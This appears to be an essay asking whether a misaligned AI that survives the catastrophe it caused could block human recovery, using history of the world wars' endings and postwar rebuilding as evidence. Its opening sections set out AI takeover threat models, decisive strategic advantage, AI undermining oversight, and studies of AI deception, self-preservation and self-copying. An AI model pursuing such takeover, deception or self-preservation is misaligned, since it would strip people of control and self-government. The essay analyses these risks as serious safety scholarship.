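# Defeat of the perpetrator as a condition for recovery, and AI as a persistent adversary

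## The argument and the terms it uses

The two world wars, of 1914–1918 and 1939–1945, are among the most destructive things people have ever deliberately done. Industrial technology made their scale possible. Railways carried armies of millions, factories produced shells, aircraft and poison gas, and in August 1945 two atomic bombs wrecked two cities. Tens of millions of people died. Yet most of the countries that fought had their economies working again within about two decades, and some people who think about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) find this encouraging. They reason that humanity recovered from catastrophes brought on by a powerful new technology, so it would probably recover from the worst results of AI as well.

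The objection to this inference is that recovery may have depended on what happened to those who did the damage. The wars ended with the aggressor states defeated or exhausted, and nobody then had the power to stop the rebuilding. A powerful AI system with goals its makers never intended might survive the catastrophe it caused and keep acting. The *perpetrator* of a catastrophe is the state, group or AI system whose deliberate action causes it. A *persistent adversary* is a perpetrator that survives the catastrophe and keeps acting to stop its victims from recovering.

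### Optimism from history and the reply to it

In his 2002 paper *Existential risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed both wars, alongside droughts and epidemics of smallpox and plague, among disasters that did not determine the long-term fate of humanity. Disasters of these types have happened many times, and people's attitudes to risk developed through trial and error in dealing with them. Bostrom did not mean this as reassurance, because hardly anything in earlier history had threatened the whole species, so people have had almost no practice in handling such a threat.

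The economist Tyler Cowen draws a more optimistic lesson from history in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He thinks that anyone redoing world history would accept the printing press again without hesitation, even though it contributed to the Wars of Religion and the bloodshed of the seventeenth century. But this comparison weighs a technology's harms against its benefits, and it relies on the assumption that humanity survived the harms.

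*Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can’t deal with?*, on AISafety.info, a site run by specialists and volunteers, gives a short popular version of the reply. On this account, civilization is fairly robust, and even the worst cases have not irreversibly ruined it, though some came close. But a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI would want to keep people from interfering with its plans, so the effects of its actions would be permanent. Trial and error on weaker systems may then be poor preparation, and people may have to succeed on the first critical try.

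This version does not explain why civilization recovered in the earlier cases, and the argument needs that explanation. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contrasts the passive damage of a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown with the harm that a capable agent does when it works against the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to spread. This contrast separates AI from most technological accidents but not from the world wars, since Nazi Germany was also an intelligent adversary that did all it could to defeat the efforts to stop it, and civilization still recovered. Anyone who wants to set the wars aside as a precedent therefore has to explain what made that recovery possible, and the proposed answer is that the aggressors lost.

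### The argument in numbered form

The objection can now go into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Recovery after the world wars required the perpetrator to lose the power to do harm.
2. A misaligned AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to dominate all its rivals.
3. It would keep that advantage.
4. It would have reason to use the advantage against human recovery.
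5. So the record of recovery from the wars does not carry over to a catastrophe of this kind.

If the argument succeeds, it removes one reason for confidence in recovery from an AI catastrophe, but it does not show that recovery would fail. Refuting premise 1 would not fully establish the optimist's position either. If some societies recovered while a strong aggressor still had power over them, defeat of the perpetrator would not be strictly necessary for recovery. But an AI with a far larger lead over its victims than any state has ever had might still be able to prevent them from recovering.

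Premises 2 to 4 form a chain in which each step assumes the one before, so their probabilities multiply. For illustration, if an AI has a 50% chance of gaining the advantage, an 80% chance of keeping it once gained, and a 50% chance of then having reason to use it against recovery, the chance of all three is 20% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). Carlsmith built his case the same way, in six conditional steps from the building of capable, planning AI systems to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. He put the probability of all six at about 5% by 2070, and raised it to over 10% in a 2022 update.

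### Three senses of recovery

*Recovery* here means a society's return to its earlier path after a catastrophe. It can refer to population, output (the goods and services an economy produces in a year) or self-government (people's power to run their own affairs without outside rule). Returning to the earlier path is a stricter test than returning to the earlier level. If output was 100 before a war and had been growing by 2% a year, the earlier path would have reached about 122 ten years later. A country whose output had only returned to 100 by then would be back at its earlier level but still about 18% below its earlier path.

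These three things can return at very different times, or one can return without another. Germany and the Soviet Union both invaded Poland in September 1939, and about a fifth of its people died in the war. By the mid-1950s Poland was producing more than before the war, but its population, within new borders, regained the prewar figure only in the late 1970s, and Moscow set the limits of Polish politics until 1989. Ireland still has fewer inhabitants than it had in 1841, before the famine of that decade, although most of the island became self-governing in 1922 and its people are now many times richer than their ancestors were.

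The encouraging record of the decades after 1945 is mainly about output, and it doesn't show recovery in the other two senses. Gruetzemacher (2026) makes a similar point about planning for AI emergencies in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, arguing that the speed of restoration is a poor measure of recovery on its own, and that an assessment should also consider whether governance continued and whether humanity kept its strategic options open.

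### Existential catastrophe

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts such events by what they lock in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form" (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he illustrated collapse with a catastrophe that brings down civilization and also ruins the environment, so the survivors can never rebuild.

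Ord's kinds of existential catastrophe match the senses of recovery fairly well. Extinction rules out any recovery of population. In an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive, but output never recovers. An unrecoverable dystopia could have a large population and a rich economy, but it would permanently lack self-government and much else that makes life worth living.

The argument about perpetrators is affected by how "existential catastrophe" is defined. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares definitions based on extinction with definitions based on lost potential. An AI that left a few million people alive but subjugated them forever would have caused an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, but not on an extinction-only one. Two of Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe also require a failure to recover, so we can't tell from the number of deaths whether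 a collapse qualifies. With the same death toll, a collapse might be an existential catastrophe if the perpetrator remains but a dark century if it is gone.

### Misaligned AI, loss of control and takeover

A *misaligned* AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject, and it can do so without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by over 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot; it had learned a skill well but was using it to pursue the wrong goal.

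The same report uses *loss of control* for cases where "one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control" and where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Misalignment makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because people may still be able to contain a system whose goals they dislike. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them. Only the active kind involves anything like a perpetrator.

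The argument relies heavily on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". In Gruetzemacher's costly cases, people contain the AI, remove the threat, and only then recover, because lifting the containment first would put them back where they started. This ordering amounts to premise 1 applied to AI. In the impossible cases, there is nothing to plan for after the event because the outcome, which need not be extinction, is locked in indefinitely.

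An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems seize control of the world's main sources of power against human wishes. Takeover and mass death could each occur without the other. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* discusses several ways people might die: killing people might help an AI gain or keep power, a failed takeover attempt might kill many, and industrial expansion after a successful one might make the planet uninhabitable.

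### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) quotes his definition of it as a technological or other lead "sufficient to enable it [the AI] to achieve complete world domination". That paper treats gaining the advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps, and it assumes for the sake of analysis that the advantage alone is not yet a catastrophe. The same separation is necessary for the numbered argument, because an AI could be able to dominate everyone and have no reason to stop anyone from rebuilding.

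The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds two qualifications. The advantage is relative to its time, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, and may require safety from all present and future attack. If the term includes that safety, premise 3 follows from premise 2 almost by definition, but premise 2 becomes much harder to establish. If the term means only enough power to win at one moment, premise 3 needs separate support.

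An AI could also destroy civilization without going on to dominate the survivors, for instance if it depended on the power stations and data centers that went down and so perished too. Such an AI would be a perpetrator but not a persistent adversary. Its surviving victims would be free to rebuild, and this objection would not stop the precedent of the wars from applying to them.

### Evidence for and against each premise

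Premise 1, that recovery required the perpetrator's defeat, is a historical claim. The relevant evidence is the terms on which the wars ended and the figures for population and output afterwards. The wars alone cannot show whether recovery depended on defeat, because the two happened close together in the same part of the world. Cases where defeat and recovery did not occur together are more useful, such as societies that recovered beside an undefeated aggressor, or conquered peoples who never recovered. Because the premise is that defeat was required, one clear recovery of output under an undefeated aggressor would refute it for output, but not for self-government.

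The evidence for premise 2, that a misaligned AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, is mostly strategic analysis, much of it about states racing to build advanced AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AI development might pass a threshold beyond which the leader could maintain and consolidate its lead indefinitely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that has only today's systems, yet give no decisive advantage over a rival only slightly behind. Catching up tends to be easier than advancing the frontier, particularly if laboratories cannot protect their models from theft, and slow progress in robotics could delay the manufacture of decisive weapons. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a decisive advantage would require the leader to undermine a nuclear power's ability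 to threaten retaliation. The leader might never achieve this if the technology spread as gradually as that of the Industrial Revolution. These doubts also apply to an AI acting on its own account, whose rivals would include its own developers. They apply less well if the AI could win over or disable the other AI systems that people were relying on for defence.

Premise 3, that the AI would keep its advantage, should be supported by evidence about how long leads last. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only from 1945 to 1949, which gives some reason to doubt the premise. But the United States did not use its monopoly to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb, so the case is weak evidence about how long a holder willing to do so would keep its lead.

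Whether an AI would have reason to use its advantage against recovery (premise 4) depends on what it would want. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* suggests that an AI might leave remote populations alone because they posed no threat, at least until they started to rebuild civilization. But Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually command. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore affect what it does, though it could keep them alive without letting them govern themselves again.

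Experiments on existing AI models also bear indirectly on premises 2 to 4. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that an uncontrollable AI might need, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They assessed whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered the whole of that property, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". The evidence on self-copying was mixed, and the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) was somewhat unfavourable to its plausibility.

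These labels grade the evidence and are not probabilities. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from the results about how capable systems are now. No study scored high on whether its findings would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties could responsibly do so, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape control would be too dangerous to run.

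## How the two world wars ended, 1918 and 1945

The argument's first premise is that recovery required the perpetrator to lose the power to do harm. Much of its appeal comes from comparing Germany's two defeats. In 1918 Germany lost the war but kept most of its territory, its officials and the means to rearm, and 21 years later it started another. In 1945 the victors occupied the whole country and replaced its government, and Germany has not attacked a neighbour since. Two cases prove little by themselves, but they are stronger evidence when combined with a theory of why an enemy that survives a war with its strength intact is dangerous, and with the evidence of what Germany intended to do if it won.

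### The armistice of 1918

Early in 1918 Germany seemed close to winning. The Bolsheviks, who had just taken power in Russia, signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk in March and gave up Finland, Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic lands. Herwig, in *War Termination in Historical Perspective*, puts the loss at half of Russia's industry and 30% of its population. Germany's commanders then staked their remaining strength on an offensive in the west, hoping to win before American troops arrived in large numbers. By 5 April the first attack had stalled and the attackers had suffered about 303,000 casualties, while almost a million German soldiers were still occupying the conquered lands in the east.

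Over the following months, discipline in the army broke down. Hungry soldiers broke off their attacks to eat captured Allied food, and a fifth of the reservists called to the front never reported. The historian Wilhelm Deist estimates that between 760,000 and a million men were evading duty in the last two months of the war. Germany's partners also left the war, Bulgaria at the end of September, the Ottoman Empire at the end of October and Austria-Hungary on 3 November. General Erich Ludendorff, who had been running the German war effort, told his staff on 1 October that fighting on was senseless and demanded an immediate request for an armistice. Sailors mutinied at the end of October rather than join a suicidal sortie against the British fleet. When the high command asked 39 senior officers on 9 November whether their men would still fight, only one answered that the troops fully supported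 the Kaiser. The Kaiser fled to the Netherlands the next day, and on 11 November delegates of the new republic signed the armistice.

German soldiers were then still in Belgium and across much of Eastern Europe. Allied troops occupied the Rhineland, in western Germany, until 1930, but most of the country was never occupied. This made it easier to deny that the army had lost. Ludendorff had already proposed that liberals and Social Democrats take over the government and make the peace, so that they would be blamed for it. In 1919 Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg testified that the home front had stabbed the army in the back. Herwig calls such statements highly inaccurate and thinks they helped to bring down the republic. He also points out that the revolution of 1918 did not purge the officer corps, diplomats, civil servants or judges.

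The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919 under threat of renewed war, limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred it from the Rhineland. But Germany still had more people and more industry than France. The restrictions would hold only while German governments obeyed them or the Allies were willing to fight to enforce them. Adolf Hitler, in power from 1933, broke both restrictions, and the Allies did not fight him over either. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, describes these violations and the German expansion that followed.

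The way the First World War ended left Germany able to start a second war, but it did not make one inevitable. The Nazi Party won under 3% of the vote in 1928, ten years after the armistice, and grew large only during the economic depression that followed. A gentler treaty would not have satisfied Hitler either, because he thought even Germany's 1914 borders were too narrow.

The perpetrator is also much harder to name for 1914 than for 1939. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders had planned for war from December 1912 and bore the most responsibility. Christopher Clark spreads the responsibility fairly evenly among the capitals of the five great powers and Belgrade, according to a post on OUPblog. The dispute has run for more than a century, and no consensus has lasted long, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. If Fischer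 was right, the main perpetrator lost in 1918 but kept the means to try again. If Clark is right, several of the perpetrators were among the victors and kept their power while Europe partially recovered in the 1920s, which makes the First World War poor evidence for premise 1.

### Surrender and occupation in 1945

The Second World War in Europe ended with Soviet and Western armies meeting in the middle of Germany. The German command surrendered unconditionally in May 1945, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France took over the government, each in its own zone. They banned the Nazi Party, tried the surviving leaders and disbanded the armed forces. In 1947 they abolished Prussia, the state that many among them blamed for German militarism. Two new German states followed in 1949, and foreign troops stayed in both.

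Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, after the two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war but before any invasion of its main islands. An American-led occupation, which lasted until 1952, dissolved the army and navy and introduced a constitution that renounces war. But the emperor kept his throne, and most of the civil service continued to work under American supervision.

The perpetrators defeated in 1945, Germany and Japan, therefore lost their power but survived as societies, and both economies later grew fast. Their regimes were gone, and neither country could rearm without the victors' consent. The victors treated Germany's lesser partners more mildly. Finland negotiated its way out of the war, and Italy had far more room to bargain than Germany did, although its surrender in 1943 was officially unconditional.

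### Why enemies fight when a deal would cost less

Weisiger observes that a deal after the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, rather than holding out for an ending of this kind, might have saved millions of people who died in the last two years of the war, though he thinks Hitler would almost certainly have refused one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, offered a model for understanding such refusals. He argued that because war is risky and destructive, there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, and that rational leaders could fail to agree on it for essentially two reasons. Each side may have private knowledge of its own strength or determination and a motive to exaggerate it. Or the two may face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal both would prefer to fighting fails because one side will later be able to break it and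 gain by doing so.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues for taking the second reason more seriously. Private knowledge is a weak explanation of long wars, since after a few years of fighting each side has a fair idea of what the other can do. It also fits 1939 badly. The British government became readier to fight as it grew surer of Hitler's aims, whereas if uncertainty about them had been its only reason for going to war, better information should have led it to offer him enough. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east.

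Powell also rejects the idea that states fight because some prizes cannot be divided. Two states that both want the whole of a city could avoid war by drawing lots for it, with the same odds that war would give them. They don't because the loser of the draw might refuse to hand the city over, which is again a commitment problem.

A small example shows how a coming shift in power can rule out every peaceful deal. Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 100 in each of four periods, or 400 in all. If they fight a decisive war, the winner takes everything that is left and each side loses 10. A would win a war now with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 to A and 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150 to B. These add up to 380, which is 20 less than the states could divide in peace, so both would do better with a peaceful split of 240 for A and 160 for B.

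But suppose B is growing stronger, so that from the second period A's chance of winning is only 0.2. B could then expect 0.8 × 300 − 10 = 230 from fighting over the remaining 300. It will accept nothing less, which leaves A at most 70. Even if B hands over the whole of the first period, peace brings A at most 100 + 70 = 170, less than the 230 it expects from fighting now, so A fights on. B may sincerely offer the division of 240 and 160, but A can foresee that B would gain by breaking its word as soon as it was strong enough.

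A smaller shift would leave room for peace. If A's later chance were 0.5, A could secure up to 160 of the remaining 300. With the first period included, its total could reach 260, more than it would get from war. In this example, every peaceful deal fails once A's later chance drops below 0.4. Powell's general condition is that fighting follows when power shifts from one period to the next by more than peace would save. Here, the value to B of fighting rises by 80, from 150 to 230, while peace saves only 20.

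A decisive victory solves A's problem because it leaves B unable to break a promise. Powell adds that a state may choose war when arming forever against a threat would cost more than trying once to remove it. This reason can apply even without a shift in power, as long as the enemy will stay dangerous.

### Fighting on because no peace would hold

Reiter (2010), in *How Wars End*, applies the commitment problem to how wars end. He argues that states which expect the enemy to break any settlement will refuse to negotiate and try to defeat it absolutely, even when the war is going badly. His best-known case is Britain in May 1940. Winston Churchill refused to seek terms even though France was falling, the Soviet Union was friendly with Germany, and the United States was nowhere near entering the war. According to Reiter, Churchill expected Hitler to demand the British fleet and colonies, and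 giving those up would itself have shifted power to Germany and left Britain at its mercy.

Weisiger accepts that mistrust explains the refusal, but he doubts that fear of a shift in power caused it. Hitler's intended terms were moderate and would have left the British Empire alone. British leaders did not think that Germany would be better able to invade after a period of peace, and Halifax believed that time was on Britain's side. But they no longer believed that Hitler would keep an agreement. Halifax, who was more open to negotiation than Churchill, compared a possible deal to the Treaty of Amiens of 1802, which brought one year of peace in 22 years of war with France. Weisiger calls this a *dispositional* commitment problem, in which leaders think that their enemy is aggressive by nature and that no losses will deter it.

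Weisiger sees a real fear of decline on the German side. Hitler believed that Germany had too little land to feed a growing population and would sooner or later fall victim to Russia. The Soviet armed forces more than quadrupled between 1933 and 1939, to over four million men, but Stalin's purge of his officers had temporarily weakened them. In 1937 Hitler was already saying that Germany must act by 1943–45 at the latest. This belief helps to explain why he repeatedly looked for a settlement with Britain but never seriously sought one with the Soviet Union. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, instead count Germany and Japan as weak but rising states, which in Fearon's and Powell's models should have kept the peace and waited. The two accounts can both be partly right, since Germany was rising in the 1930s but Hitler was convinced that the rise could not last.

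Because the Allies had no plan to destroy Germany, they could not see its conquests as self-defence, and they concluded that the aggression came from the character of the regime or of the nation. In January 1943, at Casablanca, Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender. Three months before the United States entered the war, its army and navy chiefs had already warned that an inconclusive peace would give Germany time to reorganize Europe and replenish its strength. Roosevelt thought changing German thinking might take two generations, and feared that anything less would bring a quiet period and then a third world war. Churchill blamed the Nazis and Prussia, so he was more willing than Roosevelt to consider talks with a Germany under army control. Weisiger treats this difference as a test of his theory. It is a fairly good test, because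 a policy adopted only to reassure Stalin or to please voters would not have varied with each leader's view of what made Germany aggressive.

Mistrust explains less of Germany's conduct in 1917–18, another of Reiter's cases. He asks why Germany, having beaten Russia, did not offer Britain and France a return to the prewar position in the west. A partial answer, consistent with his theory, is that a state can ease a commitment problem by seizing ground that would weaken its enemy in the next war. Herwig believes a victorious Germany would have reduced Belgium to a vassal state and kept the Channel ports. But he also quotes industrialists who wanted conquests to distract soldiers who would come home demanding higher wages and more political power. *Peace Initiatives*, from 1914-1918-online, points out that until late in 1918 both sides thought they had a reasonable chance of winning. That belief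 would have kept them fighting even if each had trusted the other completely.

In Japan's case, the puzzle is why the losing side fought on. Reiter notes that many Japanese leaders knew by the time of the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942 that the war was lost, yet they refused for years to negotiate. Silingar (2025), in *How wars end*, says defeat became unavoidable in the summer of 1944, when the Americans took Saipan. Even then, much of the leadership hoped that one more bloody battle would persuade the United States to offer better terms. This hope fits the other half of Reiter's theory, in which states fight to change the enemy's beliefs about the losses it would take to win. In August 1945 the hardliners still wanted Japan to disarm its own forces and avoid occupation. The Allies did not grant those terms, which would have left them relying on a promise, much as in 1919.

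Reiter counts about a quarter of all wars between 1815 and 1992 as absolute, meaning that the victor annexed the loser or imposed a new regime on it. Slantchev, reviewing the book, sees this as a difficulty for the theory and asks why most wars end without total victory if it is the only sure way to solve a commitment problem. Reiter replies that a state may give up hope of winning, expect its losses to escalate, capture ground that makes it safer, or find a third party to guarantee the peace. Slantchev grants that such things make peace easier, but he does not see why states must first fight to obtain them. He also questions the count, since a war that leaves the loser independent enough to rearm and seek revenge is arguably not absolute. Finally, he objects that such a general theory gives historians so much freedom in interpreting a case that they can make almost any case fit.

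These criticisms weaken premise 1 as a general rule. Both sides survive most wars, and usually neither later destroys the other, so a perpetrator's survival does not by itself prevent recovery. Reiter himself lists exceptions. Americans mistrusted the Soviet Union for decades, and deterrence was enough. Iraq turned out in 2003 to be far less dangerous than its invaders had believed. The premise is more plausible for the smaller group of aggressors who will break any agreement, and the Allies had good evidence that Hitler was one of them. He signed the Munich agreement in 1938 and occupied the rest of the Czech lands within six months. His pact with Stalin lasted less than two years, and he had always meant it to be temporary.

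### What an undefeated Germany intended for Eastern Europe

An aggressor can break a peace without wanting to stop its victims from ever recovering. At Brest-Litovsk, a victorious Germany stripped a beaten Russia of land and industry, but the treaty lapsed within the year because Germany lost in the west. Germany's plans of 1941–42 went much further. According to Weisiger, Hitler envisioned France surviving with smaller borders, but in the east he aimed to incorporate Poland, the Baltic region and Ukraine into the Reich, raze Leningrad, and leave only a remnant of Russia behind the Urals.

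*Generalplan Ost* (General Plan East) was the SS scheme for resettling these lands. Konrad Meyer, a professor of agriculture, sent the best-known version to the SS leader Heinrich Himmler in June 1942. According to *Wissenschaft, Planung, Vertreibung*, by Heinemann, Oberkrome and colleagues, it provided for five million German settlers in annexed Poland and the western Soviet Union, while the regime would enslave, expel or murder millions of Slavic and Jewish inhabitants. The plan foresaw a population of about 7.2 million in the annexed part of western Poland, of whom some four million had to be German. Meyer would regard the area as German once Germans held the land and the business owners, officials, clerks and skilled workers were German.

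The number of people to be removed is less certain than the number of settlers, because several offices drew up versions of the plan and some of those versions are lost. Globe at War's *The Wannsee Conference and Generalplan Ost* (2012), a blog post, gives at least 31 million people from Poland, Belorussia, Ukraine and the Baltic states. That figure is common in histories of the plan and comes from an official's comments on a lost SS draft. An SS general testified after the war that Himmler had spoken of 20 to 30 million Slavs and Jews dying.

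Germany planned to take food from the region before it planned to settle the region. Officials preparing the invasion of the Soviet Union met on 2 May 1941, and the minutes record their view that "tens of millions" would starve if Germany took what it needed. Guidelines issued three weeks later under Herbert Backe, the senior official at the food ministry, proposed cutting off the southern farmland from the regions that could not feed themselves, including Moscow and Leningrad. Arnold and Lübbers (2007), in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*, do not deny that Backe worked out these ideas on Hitler's instructions, but they dispute how far the ideas became orders for the army. The minutes are the only record of what people said at the meeting, and they do not list who attended. Alex Kay, the historian Arnold and Lübbers criticize, compares the meeting's importance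 to that of the Wannsee conference on the murder of the Jews, though he has also written that the planners had no clear idea how to carry out the starvation policy.

These plans would have prevented recovery in two of its three senses. The population could not have returned to its earlier path, because the planners meant to replace much of it, and self-government would have ended for good. Output might eventually have passed its prewar level, but for the benefit of the settlers. Meyer's planners wanted a productive farming region, and they admitted in their text that they could not do without the labour of the people already living there.

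Germany carried out only part of this, but on an enormous scale. The murder of the Jews went furthest, with about six million dead across Europe. Starting in autumn 1939, the occupiers deported hundreds of thousands of Poles from the annexed provinces to make room for Germans, according to the Deutsches Historisches Museum. Deliberate starvation killed about four million Soviet citizens, according to The New York Review of Books. The most notorious case was the siege of Leningrad, where between 600,000 and a million civilians died, most of them from starvation. The toll from hunger was still far below the tens of millions of deaths predicted in the minutes of May 1941, partly because the army never had enough troops to seal off whole regions and partly because Germany came to need the inhabitants as workers. The settlement plan depended on winning the war, and little of it survived after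 the fighting turned against Germany in 1943. As the Red Army advanced over the next two years, most of the settlers fled west with the retreating German troops.

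## How fast the belligerents rebuilt after 1945

By the autumn of 1945 Germany and Japan could no longer harm anyone, and they and their former victims began to rebuild. Output recovered surprisingly fast in most of the richer countries. The cause is harder to establish, and it bears on premise 1. If surviving skills or American money account for the recovery, the aggressors' defeat may have mattered less than it seems.

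### Losses and growth in Germany, Japan and France

Broadberry and Harrison (2008), in *Economics of the World Wars*, estimate that the Second World War caused about 55 million premature deaths. Nearly all were in six countries: 25 million in the Soviet Union, 10 million in China, 6.5 million in Germany, 5 million in Poland, 2.4 million in Japan and 1.7 million in Yugoslavia. The war also destroyed about 17% of German industry's fixed assets and 34% of Japan's. France, which Germany occupied from 1940 to 1944, lost far fewer people, roughly 600,000, but its output fell about as far as Japan's.

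The table gives the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of output per head in three of these countries. The German figures cover East and West together.

| | Lowest point (1938 = 100) | Back at the 1938 level | 1973 (1938 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 44 (1946) | 1954 | 240 |
| Japan | 55 (1945) | 1953 | 467 |
| France | 54 (1944) | 1949 | 294 |

Output per head took longer to reach the path it would have followed without the war than to regain its prewar level. If that path was growth of 2% a year from 1938, France caught up with it in the mid-1950s, and Germany and Japan in about 1960. The 2% is only an assumption, and 1938 is an awkward starting point for Germany and Japan because rearmament had already raised their output. But by 1973 all three countries were well above the level that 2% growth would have given them.

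Self-government returned on a different timetable. France regained it in 1944, Japan in 1952 and West Germany, in most respects, in 1955. East Germany held its first free national election in 1990.

### The phoenix factor

In *The Costs of Major Wars*, Organski and Kugler (1977) tracked the power of winners, losers and neutrals in 32 cases, measuring power mainly by total output. Major wars made little lasting difference to the winners and neutrals. The losers fell behind at first, but then their recovery accelerated, and after 15 to 20 years they had regained their prewar standing. Organski and Kugler called this the *phoenix factor*.

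The phoenix factor concerns countries that lose wars, and the main losers of the Second World War were the aggressors. Germany and Japan rebuilt while the victors still had troops there and could have stopped them. This complicates the comparison with AI, because people who had lost a war against an AI would be in the position of the Germans and Japanese in 1945, and their recovery would depend on what the victor allowed.

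Broadberry and Harrison similarly report that, among 18 countries, those whose output per head fell further between 1938 and 1945 tended to grow more between 1945 and 1973. Part of this is arithmetic, since growth measured from an unusually low starting point looks fast. Most of the 18 were rich, and the sample excludes the Soviet Union, China, Poland, Japan and Yugoslavia, five of the six countries with the most deaths.

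By 1929, the economies hit hardest by the First World War had also regained ground, although Germany had kept the means to rearm. This counts somewhat against premise 1, at least for output over a single decade. But the poorer countries in the group caught up with the richer ones only after 1945, so Broadberry and Harrison think the Allies designed a much better international order the second time.

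### Bombed cities

Comparisons between countries are crude because countries differ in so many ways, whereas cities within one country share a government and a currency. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used the American bombing of Japan to test whether a sudden shock permanently changes a city's relative size. The bombers targeted 66 cities and destroyed about half the built-up area of the typical one. Roughly 80% of the 300 or so cities in the sample were almost undamaged, some for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects. Sapporo, for example, was largely out of range.

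Davis and Weinstein estimated how much of any wartime loss in its share of the national population a city later regained. If the losses were permanent, a city's wartime loss would not help predict its later growth, and the coefficient linking the two would be 0. If cities regained the whole loss, the coefficient would be −1, so a city that had shrunk by an extra 10% by 1947 would then grow by about an extra 10%. Because people also moved for reasons unrelated to the bombing, the estimate uses only the part of the wartime change that could be predicted from deaths and destroyed buildings.

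Across 303 cities, the typical city had fully regained its relative size by 1960 (a coefficient of −1.05). When Davis and Weinstein allowed for each city's growth before the war, they estimated that the typical city had regained about three-quarters of its loss by 1960 (−0.76) and all of it by 1965 (−1.03).

These figures don't measure how fast Japan as a whole recovered. If the war had halved the population everywhere in the country, each city's share would have stayed the same. In most of the bombed cities, the population fell mainly because people fled. Deaths averaged only 1% of the population in the 144 cities with casualties, so much of the measured recovery could be refugees going home.

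Hiroshima and Nagasaki are better tests, because the atomic bombs killed too many people for returning refugees alone to restore the population. In Davis and Weinstein's data, the immediate deaths were 20.8% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, figures they acknowledge are too low. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima seems to have taken a little longer than most cities.

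*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) examines Hiroshima block by block. The bomb destroyed almost every structure within two kilometres of the centre but left many buildings on the outskirts standing. The city government estimates that 140,000 of the roughly 350,000 people in the city had died by the end of 1945. The centre had become the emptiest part of the city, but within five years it was again the main hub of business and housing.

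Takeda and Yamagishi explain much of the return to the centre by *agglomeration*, the benefit that people and firms get from being near many others. Natural advantages such as altitude and access to water do not explain the return. They built a model of where people choose to live and work, and estimated it from data for 1955 to 1975. The model predicted the centre's recovery only when it included agglomeration, but it then also allowed an outcome in which the centre stayed empty because nobody wanted to move to a place that nobody else was moving to.

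Which of these outcomes a city reaches may depend on what its people expect. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest that reconstruction plans, property rights, the tram network and popular stories of rebuilding led people to expect the centre to revive. This part of their explanation is more tentative than the measurement of the recovery. If it is right, a credible threat of another attack might keep a city from recovering even if the attack never came.

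### Why output came back so fast

Most of the people who knew how to run factories, railways and ministries survived. Broadberry and Harrison estimate that the war destroyed about 9% of Germany's human assets and 6% of Japan's. They write that people were lost at a higher rate than physical capital, but their percentages show the reverse for Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. The damage to industry was also smaller than photographs of the ruins suggest. In western Germany, wartime investment added capacity faster than bombing removed it, so industry there ended the war with more and newer equipment than it started with.

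Another explanation comes from growth theory. Where capital is scarce, each new machine or bridge adds more to output, so investment earns a higher return and rebuilding should be fast. In a common textbook formula, output per head rises with the cube root of capital per head. Losing half the capital would then cut output by about 21% and raise the return on new investment by about 59%, for example from 10% a year to almost 16%.

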